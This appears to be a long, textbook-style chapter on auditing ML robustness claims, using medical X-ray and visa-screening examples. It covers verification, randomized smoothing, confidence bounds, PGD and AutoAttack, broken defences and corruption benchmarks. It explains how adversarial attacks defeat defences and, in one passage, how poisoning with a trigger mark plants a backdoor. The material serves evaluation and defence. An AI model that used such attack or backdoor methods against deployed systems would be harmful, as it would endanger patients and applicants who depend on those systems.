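Rounding is another difficulty because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong answers from a tool called SobolBox rose from 55 to 437. SobolBox relies on sampling and does not claim to give strict proofs, but the increase shows how many verdicts can depend on a tiny margin. The audit file should therefore record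 the verifier's version and the hardware and number format that the hospital will use to run the model.

### Randomized smoothing

Networks too large for exact verification can still receive a probabilistic guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen et al., 2019) obtains one by adding random noise to the input. The method treats the network as a black box, so it works on a network of any size or design that the evaluator can run many times.

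1. The evaluator chooses a noise level σ (sigma) and makes noisy copies of the image, adding a random amount to each pixel from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. The model classifies the copies. The answer it gives most often becomes the answer of a new "smoothed" classifier.
3. The evaluator makes a fresh and larger set of noisy copies, counts how often the model gives that answer, and calculates a lower confidence bound *p* on its true probability.
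4. If *p* is above 0.5, the evaluator certifies a radius *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise the method gives no guarantee for that image.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *p* = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. This is the two-class version of the bound, which groups all the other answers into one class.

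The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the image by a distance *d* moves the centre of the noise by *d*. The evaluator knows how often the model gives the top answer but not which noisy images receive it. The probability of that answer falls most if a flat boundary, at right angles to the change, separates those images from the rest. It is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half while *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). No other arrangement gives a lower probability, so the smoothed classifier must keep its answer within that distance.

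Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels (a common input size), allows each pixel to change by about 0.005, or a little over one brightness level in 255. A new scanner that made every pixel 0.05 brighter would move the image by 11.2, nearly ten times the certified radius. The smoothed model might still give the right answer, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

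Testing more noisy copies does little to enlarge the radius. If all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same answer, the 95% lower bound on the probability of that answer is 0.997 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.37. If all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is still only 2.01. More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but the model must then classify noisier images. At σ = 0.5, the noise could easily hide a small abnormality on an X-ray.

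The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that runs the original model on the original image doesn't get the guarantee. The guarantee is statistical, so a certificate can be wrong. If each has a 5% chance of error, up to 50 in every 1,000 could be wrong on average, which is a good reason to require higher confidence for each image.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats the result of Cohen and colleagues as one case of a general guarantee that extends beyond pixels and doesn't require normal noise or continuous data. The evaluator still has to choose the noise in advance, and that choice determines which changes the guarantee covers.

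### How many cases a test needs

The X-ray claim is about sensitivity on real images from new scanner types, so the evidence must come from such images. A sample of them gives only an estimate. If the model flags 93 of 100 true cases, its sensitivity over all similar patients might be higher or lower than 0.93.

The Wilson method turns the estimate into a lower bound. For an observed proportion *q* in *n* cases, the bound is

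[*q* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence. With 93 of 100 cases, the bound is about 0.876. A model with a true sensitivity of 0.876 would do this well by luck about one time in 20, so the result doesn't support a claim of 0.90. With 465 of 500, the observed sensitivity is the same but the bound is 0.909, and the claim passes. At an observed 0.93 the bound reaches 0.90 with roughly 270 cases.

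With a one-sided bound, a model must flag 187 of 200 cases, because the whole 5% risk of error is on the side where sensitivity is too low. The earlier test plan used the lower end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval, a stricter rule that required 189. Either rule is defensible if the plan specifies it before the test.

A small test is also risky for the developer. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 0.93 would pass the one-sided test only about 29% of the time with 100 cases, a little under 75% with 500, and about 96% with 1,000. These case counts include only patients who have the disease. If one X-ray in 20 shows it, finding 500 cases takes about 10,000 X-rays, and the claim has to hold for each scanner type separately.

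Showing that failures are rare takes still larger samples. Suppose a developer claims that the software crashes on fewer than one image in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no crash in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995, so the developer needs that many trials without a crash to support the claim at 95% confidence. If there is one crash, the developer needs about 4,740 trials. For a limit of one in a million, it takes about three million trials without a crash.

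All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, which medical images often aren't. Patients at one hospital share equipment, staff and local habits, so a second case from that hospital adds less information than a case from somewhere else. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per hospital and ρ measures how alike cases from the same hospital are. If the 500 cases come from ten hospitals with 50 each, and ρ is only 0.02, they provide about as much information as 253 independent cases. The lower bound drops from 0.909 to 0.899 and the claim narrowly fails. The bounds also assume that the team tests once. Choosing the best of several versions on the same images makes the result look better than it is.

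### Why the guarantees stop at the tested conditions

A confidence bound describes the population from which the cases were drawn. That population is easy to get wrong for the X-ray claim, because 500 images from three new scanner types are a large sample of images but a sample of only three scanner types. Even if the auditor had picked those three at random from all new types, and the model had truly met the standard on each, the 95% upper bound on the share of new types where it falls short would be 63%. Getting that bound below 5% would take 59 types without a failure. It is much easier to limit the claim to the tested types and name them.

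Collecting more images from the original hospital doesn't help either. In the Spanish study, it would only have given a more precise answer about Fujifilm images.

Proofs have the same problem. One of the traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition classifies 96.5% of German signs correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the comparison uses only types of sign that also appear in the German data. In the competition, verifiers check whether small pixel changes to German images can alter the network's answer. A proof that they cannot would give a buyer in China no information about how well the network classifies Chinese signs.

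No test can give a useful guarantee if the new population may differ from the old one in any way. If the model fails on some kind of image, however rare, a new population could consist entirely of such images. Sensitivity would then be zero, although the original test result would be the same. Even a model with no errors isn't safe, because the correct answers can change. If a hospital redefines which findings count as urgent, an X-ray that the model rightly left in the ordinary queue may now need a flag.

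To get a guarantee, the auditor has to assume some limit on the change. The auditor could assume that the populations of true cases differ by at most δ, meaning that no set of cases gains or loses more than δ in probability. Sensitivity can then fall by at most δ. With a lower bound of 0.909 and a requirement of 0.90, the claim holds only if δ is below about 0.009, so less than 1% of the cases can be different. Alternatively, the auditor could assume that no kind of case becomes more than twice as common. The failure rate can then at most double, from 9.1% to 18.2%, which guarantees a sensitivity of only about 0.82. Both results are mathematically sound, but someone has to justify the assumption, which is hardest for a scanner whose images nobody has seen.

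A verifier can cover a more realistic change if engineers can describe it precisely. In another set of competition problems, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier reads all the versions in a given range correctly. Engineers could try the same with a formula for how scanners turn X-ray exposure into pixel values. The proof would then hold for every setting in the formula. Engineers can find out whether a real scanner follows the formula only by taking images with it.

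### What an auditor may write

The wording should include the conditions on which each result depends. The results below are invented.

| Evidence | What the auditor may write |
|---|---|
| Verifier | "For 412 of 500 test images, the verifier proved that the model's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than two brightness levels. It found counterexamples for 31 and ran out of time on 57." |
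| Randomized smoothing | "For 380 of 500 test images, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer under any change with a Euclidean distance below 1.16. Confidence is 99.9% for each image." |
| Sample of real cases | "On scanner type B, the model flagged 465 of 500 independent true cases. The one-sided 95% lower bound on sensitivity is 0.909 for patients and equipment like those sampled." |
| No failures seen | "The software processed 2,995 independently sampled images without a crash. At 95% confidence, it crashes on fewer than one in 1,000 images of this kind." |

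The 57 images on which the verifier timed out should be counted separately because they are neither passes nor failures. They would remain undecided even if an attack found no counterexample, since a stronger attack might find one.

Only the sample of real cases supports the X-ray claim. If the developer wants credit for the proofs or the smoothing results, it should make a separate claim about small pixel changes. The auditor should also ask the developer to replace the words "scanner types absent from its training data" with a list of the scanner types tested. A hospital that buys a scanner not on the list would then know it needs new evidence.

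## What deliberate attacks on a model show

The X-ray claim excludes deliberately altered images, which is reasonable in a hospital where nobody gains by fooling the triage software. But suppose an immigration authority uses a similar model to screen visa applicants for tuberculosis, and applicants upload their own X-ray files. Some would then have a reason to alter an image so that the model misses the disease. The developer would need a separate claim for this use, and somebody would have to test it by attacking the model.

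### Writing the threat model

The auditor starts with the threat model, which for visa screening might look like this.

| Part | Visa screening |
|---|---|
| Goal | The model fails to flag an X-ray that shows tuberculosis |
| Knowledge | Everything about the software, including its weights and any defences, because the attacker has obtained a copy |
| Permitted changes | Up to two brightness levels in every pixel, too little for a radiologist to notice |
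| Queries | Unlimited, because the attacker can run the copy at home |
| Left out | Submitting another person's X-ray; tampering with the training data |

The attacker's goal determines what the tester measures. These applicants only want the model to miss disease, so the tester attacks images of true cases and measures sensitivity. If a model has many possible answers, the attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A particular wrong answer is harder to produce, so a developer who tests only for that will overstate the model's robustness.

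*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that a convincing threat model assumes the attacker at least knows the model's design and training method and can query it. Hiding the weights may help less than developers expect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that an attacker who sees only the model's final answers can do as well as one who uses the weights, given enough queries. Adversarial examples built on a similar model and transferred to the target are a weaker test. An auditor learns little if a developer has tested only with these, since even the best transfer attacks typically work less than half the time.

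A limit on queries is reasonable only if somebody enforces it. The authority could accept one upload per applicant, but that would not stop anyone who owned the software from querying it repeatedly. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. A model is no more robust if a defence makes an adversarial example take ten seconds to find instead of one.

### Projected gradient descent

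Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack on an image classifier when the tester has the weights. The tester chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on one image. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If *p* is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if *p* is 0.1 it is about 2.3. The tester then looks for the permitted change to the image that makes the loss as large as possible.

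The gradient of the loss indicates, for each pixel, whether a lighter or a darker value would raise the loss. If the threat model lets every pixel change by at most ε, each step of the attack is

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)))

where *x*ᵢ is the image after *i* steps, *y* is the correct class, *L* is the loss and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so each pixel moves by α, up or down. Proj, the projection, brings back any pixel that has gone past the limit.

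Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, ε is two levels and α is one level. If brightening the pixel keeps raising the loss, the first two steps take it to 101 and 102. The third would take it to 103, but the projection returns it to 102. Each step also adjusts the other pixels. The gradient is accurate only close to the current image, so the tester recalculates it at every step. Testers usually start from a random point within the limits and repeat the attack from several such points. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

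The result is the model's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate models with PGD, Madry and colleagues popularised the term, and researchers now routinely report it alongside ordinary accuracy.

### Why the result is only an upper bound

The true robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted change produces a wrong answer. It cannot be higher than the measured figure, because each successful attack yields an altered image that anyone can run through the model to confirm the error. It may be lower, because an attack can fail simply because the tester searched badly. A stronger attack can therefore lower the measured figure but not raise it.

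Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound, called certified accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give an example where the two bounds nearly meet. Their attacks reduced a handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy to 93.96%, and its developers had proved that it would be at least 93.32%. Most large networks have no such proof, so the auditor has only the upper bound.

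A confidence interval does not solve this problem. If the visa model still flags 310 of 500 attacked images, the Wilson method gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.584 on its sensitivity. That bound accounts for chance in the choice of images, but a better attack could still push sensitivity far below it.

An attack can easily miss inputs that would fool a model. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves its answers unchanged but can stop PGD from working. If the correct class then scores 200 more than any other, the probability of each other class is at most about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient becomes zero too, so PGD stays at its starting point. Croce and Hein found a published model with this problem. Its accuracy was 81.30% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 79.67%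 under a form of PGD that used the cross-entropy loss. When they switched to a loss that does not depend on the size of the scores, accuracy fell to 41.16%.

### Defences that only appeared to work

Researchers have proposed many defences, which are changes to a model or its inputs meant to make attacks fail. Athalye and colleagues examined nine accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors claimed they worked against attackers with full access to the model, but offered no proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The team broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits of the original threat models.

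One of these defences, thermometer encoding, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to classify images but replaced it with a smooth ramp to calculate the gradient. Another defence randomly resized each image and added a blank border, so a gradient calculated for one random choice did not suit the next. Its inventors had called an attack that accounted for many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging the gradient over such choices.

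The two defences that survived were forms of adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%, because the inventors of the combination had trained the model against an attack that was too weak.

By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence was testing it with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is finished and with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show what share of all defences would fail, but they reported every defence they chose.

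One of the thirteen, *k*-winners-take-all, keeps the *k* largest values in each layer of a network and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point does not predict the loss a short distance away. The inventors had run attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues ran 400, noticed that the loss fluctuated instead of rising steadily, and averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image.

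Another defence's inventors had tested it with a non-standard version of PGD that leaves out the sign function, and later said the omission was intentional. In one of their tests, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and 32% with another common loss, although the two rates usually differ by a few points at most. That gap led Tramèr and colleagues to read the code. Their own attack then reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the defence, which was supposed to detect adversarial examples, detected none.

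Designing an attack for each defence takes skill and time, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD, with different losses, that reduce their own step size when they stop making progress. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. On 48 of 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

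| Defence | First reported | After a stronger attack | Tested again by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and borders | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| *k*-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| A separate detector for each class | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |
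| Adversarial training alone | 47.0% | 44.0% | Croce and Hein |

The rows involve different images and attack limits, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Errors this large can reverse a ranking. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein list with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the one with the highest reported robust accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.5% under AutoAttack. Another fell only from 62.5% to 59.5%, so a buyer who relied on the published figures would have chosen a much weaker model.

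### RobustBench and recent re-evaluations

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In April 2026 its leading CIFAR-10 model, which dates from 2024, classified 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, finds that the newest robust models lose less accuracy on ordinary images than early ones did, but still trail ordinary models substantially, especially on harder sets of images.

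For each model, the RobustBench leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured. RobustBench invites outsiders to submit better attacks, and these still change the rankings. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to a trained network, would rank first with its 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the filtering step lowers this to 73.10%, which puts it second. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, an adapted attack lowers its accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, and it again ranks second.

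The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They predict that larger models and more data will raise robust accuracy slowly, to a ceiling of about 90%. From a small trial with human volunteers, they estimate that people would also reach only about 90% on attacked images, because some of the images no longer match their original labels. A few of the recorded failures are therefore not mistakes. In the visa example, a radiologist should check that the disease is still visible in a sample of the successful attacks.

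Newer defences have failed for familiar reasons. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review that comes with a testing tool, describes a re-evaluation of diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to clean an image before classification. Earlier testers had inflated the results by calculating gradients wrongly and running the random cleaning step only once per image. The review also reports that TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings, so adversarial training needs checking too.

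Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, attribute many unreliable test results to mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. They built AttackBench to compare attack implementations under the same conditions. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still uses a single-step attack as its main gradient-based test, although it describes PGD as substantially stronger.

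For language models, recent adaptive evaluations have likewise found published defences weaker than first reported.

### Rules for an audit

Auditors should treat AutoAttack as a minimum test, as Croce and Hein recommend. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can be enough, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack left one version of *k*-winners-take-all with an accuracy of 18.5%, while an attack designed for that defence reduced it almost to zero. AutoAttack may also need changes before it will run on the visa model, because one of its losses uses the scores of four classes and the visa model only decides whether to flag an image.

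An adapted attack should cover the whole system. Suppose the visa software, like the X-ray product discussed earlier, reports "no abnormality" whenever its filter rejects a poor image. An applicant then only has to get the image rejected, and a tester who attacks the model without the filter will miss this weakness. Tramèr and colleagues also advise testers to identify the part a defence really depends on and to keep the attack as simple as possible, since every extra component can introduce errors.

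The tester needs to check the attack as well as the model. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading the attack:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than one with access.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit, and so could replace it entirely.
- Random changes find adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
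- A larger permitted change does not make the attack more successful.

The second sign was already visible in the original results for thermometer encoding. Adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the model reduced it only to 80%. The same sign appears in Croce and Hein's figures for *k*-winners-take-all, where Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4% and the two versions of PGD reduced it only to 32.3% and 40.0%.

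If any of these signs appears, the tester should improve the attack before reporting a result. If none appears, the attack may still be flawed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs miss some cases, particularly when the defence adds random noise inside the network. The tester should also check whether more steps or starting points would change the result. For the defence with a separate detector for each class, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 200 and used ten random starting points. Accuracy fell by only one more percentage point, which they took as one reason to think their figure was close to the truth.

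Testers should report how much effort they put into the attacks, because even a small reduction in effort can change the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images, left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40. It estimates that these changes made its scores about 0.5% higher than those on the leaderboard. The audit file should list the attacks and the number of steps, starting points, queries and images, and describe the attacks that failed. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of effort, since Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often stops improving after a few steps.

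Finally, someone other than the defence's inventor should carry out the attack. Carlini and colleagues published guidelines in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises them as using adaptive attacks, using several different kinds of attack and verifying that the attacks have converged. Croce and Hein found that even papers whose authors tried to follow the guidelines could overestimate robustness. An inventor who has failed to break a defence has little reason to keep trying, while an outsider may gain from continuing. The outsider needs the weights and the code to attack the defence properly. Tramèr and colleagues could obtain code for all thirteen defences, and the inventors of twelve confirmed that the new attacks worked.

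For the visa model, the auditor might write: "The tester had full access to this version and changed no pixel by more than two brightness levels. The model still flagged 310 of 500 confirmed cases. The tester spent ten working days and used AutoAttack, modified for two classes, and an attack designed for the image filter. A stronger attack could reduce the number of cases flagged." This evidence can disprove a developer's claim of a minimum sensitivity under attack, but it cannot establish that claim.

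### Poisoned training data

The visa threat model leaves out poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. The attacker might add X-rays of sick patients with a small mark in one corner, all labelled healthy, so that the trained model classifies diseased X-rays with that mark as healthy. Sensitivity on ordinary held-out images could stay normal. PGD could also fail to detect the problem, because the mark may change a few pixels by far more than two brightness levels.

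An auditor testing for poisoning therefore begins by finding out who supplied each batch of data and who could have edited it. Engineers can retrain the model without a suspect batch and compare the two versions. They can also plant marked images in a copy of the training data to see whether the team's usual checks catch them. If these tests find no poisoning, that conclusion covers only the kinds of tampering the team looked for.

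### Whether such attacks are realistic

Critics of this testing often object that attacks with tiny pixel changes are rare in practice. Someone who can edit every pixel of a file can usually do something simpler. For example, a visa applicant could submit a healthy friend's X-ray, which requires no mathematics and shows a radiologist no sign of tampering. Researchers also use the per-pixel limit partly because it makes the projection easy to calculate, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within it.

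The usual reply is that an attack's relevance depends on the threat model. Tamponi and colleagues point out that protection against attacks is crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Small changes to an image are a realistic concern when the attacker controls the file but needs the picture to stay recognisable, for example to get banned content past an automatic filter.

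This reply seems right, but it means a developer has to explain why an attacker would bother with small changes. In the visa example, the explanation is weak as long as applicants can send someone else's X-ray. The authority could prevent that by taking the X-rays at its own clinics. Applicants would then never handle the files, which would also make altering the pixels much harder. An auditor could reasonably recommend this before the authority pays for a more robust model.

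## What tests under simulated everyday changes show

Most systems encounter fog, new equipment and misspelt words far more often than attacks. Testers can simulate such changes by altering their test data or using data from a new source. These tests usually measure average performance under changes not tailored to the model, whereas the attacks in the last section search for the worst permitted change to each image.

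### Corrupted images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately damaged photographs made from the test images of ImageNet, a standard collection in 1,000 categories. ImageNet-C covers 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and file compression, each at five levels of severity.

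Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older image classifier. For one kind of corruption, the corruption error is

CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅)

where *E*ₛ is the model's error rate at severity *s* and *A*ₛ is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 results.

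Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, while AlexNet's are 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The model's corruption error is 200/300, or 67%, meaning it makes a third fewer errors than AlexNet. On clean images, its error rate is 20% and AlexNet's is 40%. The *relative* corruption error subtracts these clean error rates first, which leaves a total of 100 percentage points for each model and a ratio of 100%. Fog therefore adds as much error to the model as to AlexNet, and the model's advantage in fog is the same 20 points it has on clean images.

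Real models showed a similar pattern. The newer ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, against 43.5% for AlexNet, and its mCE was 76.7%, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative robustness. The mCE is also an average over very different results. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for brightness changes but 89% for frosted-glass blur. Another network, VGG-11, easily beat AlexNet on clean images but did worse on pixelated ones.

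These tests take little work, because the tester already has the labels and can produce as many images as needed. But a good score on 15 corruptions is weak evidence that a model will handle a different one. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types.

### Data from places and times left out of training

Artificial changes can also be a poor guide to real ones. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) cite a method that made models more robust on a standard set of photographs but consistently less robust on satellite images. Their WILDS collection contains ten datasets with real changes, split by hospital, camera, country, year or another natural boundary. The tumour dataset, for example, has tissue images from five hospitals, and developers train a model on images from some hospitals and test it on images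 from another.

One dataset tests how well models identify land use in satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and a model's final score is its accuracy in the region where it does worst. One model was right for 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. The training data included Africa, but with far fewer images. Having few images from a region is a different problem from having none, and may need a different remedy.

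WILDS can't show how often a change of place or time harms a model's performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which performance fell substantially. They left out others in which it didn't, such as one on recognising objects in street scenes from different locations.

A developer with images from scanner types A, B and C could train on two types and test on the third, repeating this so that each type is the test set once. This makes sensible use of scarce data, but it produces three different models. If the developer then trains a fourth model on all three types and releases it, none of the three tests was run on the released model.

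### Behavioural tests of language systems

Held-out text has the same weakness as held-out images, because it tends to share the training text's biases. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a software engineering method to look for specific faults. Their tool, CheckList, helps testers list the abilities a system needs, such as handling negation, and write many small tests of each. The examples below come from their tests of Google's sentiment analysis service, which classifies text as positive or negative.

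| Type of test | Example | Correct behaviour | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food" | Negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Change the place name in a message to an airline | Same answer | 20.8% |
| Directional | Add "You are lame" to a message to an airline | No more positive than before | 34.6% |

The results date from 2019 and 2020, so they don't describe the current service. They also don't show how often it fails in use, because the testers wrote the sentences to expose faults and customers may rarely write anything like them. They are useful for locating problems. For example, BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained for the same task, scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard test set, but on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. In a separate trial, practitioners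 who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who worked without it.

### Metamorphic tests

Invariance and directional tests are versions of metamorphic testing, which engineers use when nobody knows the right answer. The tester specifies how two outputs should relate instead of comparing each output with a label. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to models that predict whether two questions mean the same thing. Swapping the order of the questions should make no difference, but it changed BERT's prediction for 4.4% of pairs and RoBERTa's for 2.2%.

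This would be useful for X-rays, where a reliable label may require a CT scan. A tester could take 1,000 unlabelled images from a new scanner, save a copy of each in another lossless file format, and run both versions through the software. Any difference in the output is a fault. However, software that flagged nothing would also pass, so the test cannot establish sensitivity. The tester also has to be right about how a change should affect the output. A chest X-ray, for example, can't be mirrored as harmlessly as a photograph of a cat, because mirroring moves the heart to the other side.

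The same method measures a language model's sensitivity to rewording. Suppose a model answers patients' questions, and a tester writes each question in five ways that should get the same answer. The model answers 90% of the questions correctly in each wording. If its errors fall on the same questions each time, 90% of questions get a correct answer in all five wordings. If the errors are independent across wordings, the share is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Average accuracy is 90% in both cases, so the tester should also report how many questions the model answers correctly in every wording.

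Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. The tester should therefore also repeat the original wording several times, to separate this variation from the effect of rewording. In an early test of rewording, Ribeiro and colleagues paraphrased questions and asked BERT and RoBERTa whether each paraphrase was a duplicate of the original. BERT was wrong 69% of the time and RoBERTa 25%. Both models are small by current standards, so an auditor needs new figures for the model and instructions in use.

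### Same data, same code, different model

Developers often treat two models with the same held-out accuracy as interchangeable. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether they are by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same images with the same code. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. They tested all the copies on clean images and on ImageNet-C at its highest severity.

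| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies had nearly identical accuracy on clean images, but their accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Picking the copy with the best clean accuracy would not have helped, because the team found no clear correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on any of the corruptions.

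D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many different models can do equally well on the training data and the held-out test, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate of transmission, β, and the number of days a person stays infectious, *D*. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early data can determine only that difference. With invented values, for example, β = 0.5 and *D* = 5 give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, as do β = 0.4 and *D* = 10. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts a peak with 23% of the population infected at once, and the second predicts 40%.

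The team found the same pattern in medical systems. They trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The copies differed more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of those images did not easily explain the extra variation. Copies of a model that classifies skin conditions also varied in accuracy on some skin types, though much of that variation could be chance.

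Another of their models predicts kidney injury from hospital records. The team shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. This is close to a metamorphic test, since the predictions of a model that relied on the patient's physiology should change little. Performance fell, and copies of the model differed more from one another. Two copies that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions, mostly at different points in patients' records.

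With underspecification, a model that behaves well in the new setting may be just as accurate on the held-out data as one that behaves badly. When the team removed the time of day from the kidney model's data in a preliminary experiment, the model's ordinary performance stayed the same. The handwriting on X-rays is a different case, because there the wrong behaviour improves the held-out score.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies only to the trained model tested, not to its design or training method. Each retrained version therefore needs its own test, even if the data and code are unchanged. The tester should use the exact file that the developer will release. A developer may train ten copies and keep the one that does best on scanner C, but must then measure its sensitivity on fresh images from C. Averaging the answers of all ten may not solve the problem,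 because the average includes the copies that do badly.

### When the average passes and fog fails

A hypothetical model that recognises traffic signs from a moving car has an accuracy of 92% on clean images, 84% on average across 15 corruptions, and 71% in fog. The acceptance criterion allows a drop of at most 10 percentage points.

| Test | Accuracy | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | 84% | 8 points | Pass |
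| Fog | 71% | 21 points | Fail |

Fog barely lowers the average, which would be 84.9% over the other 14 corruptions. Yet the model misreads 29% of signs in fog, compared with 8% in clear weather. The fog score is also an average, taken over five severities. If accuracy at those severities is 85%, 80%, 73%, 64% and 53%, the model meets the criterion only in the lightest fog and misreads 47% of signs in the thickest.

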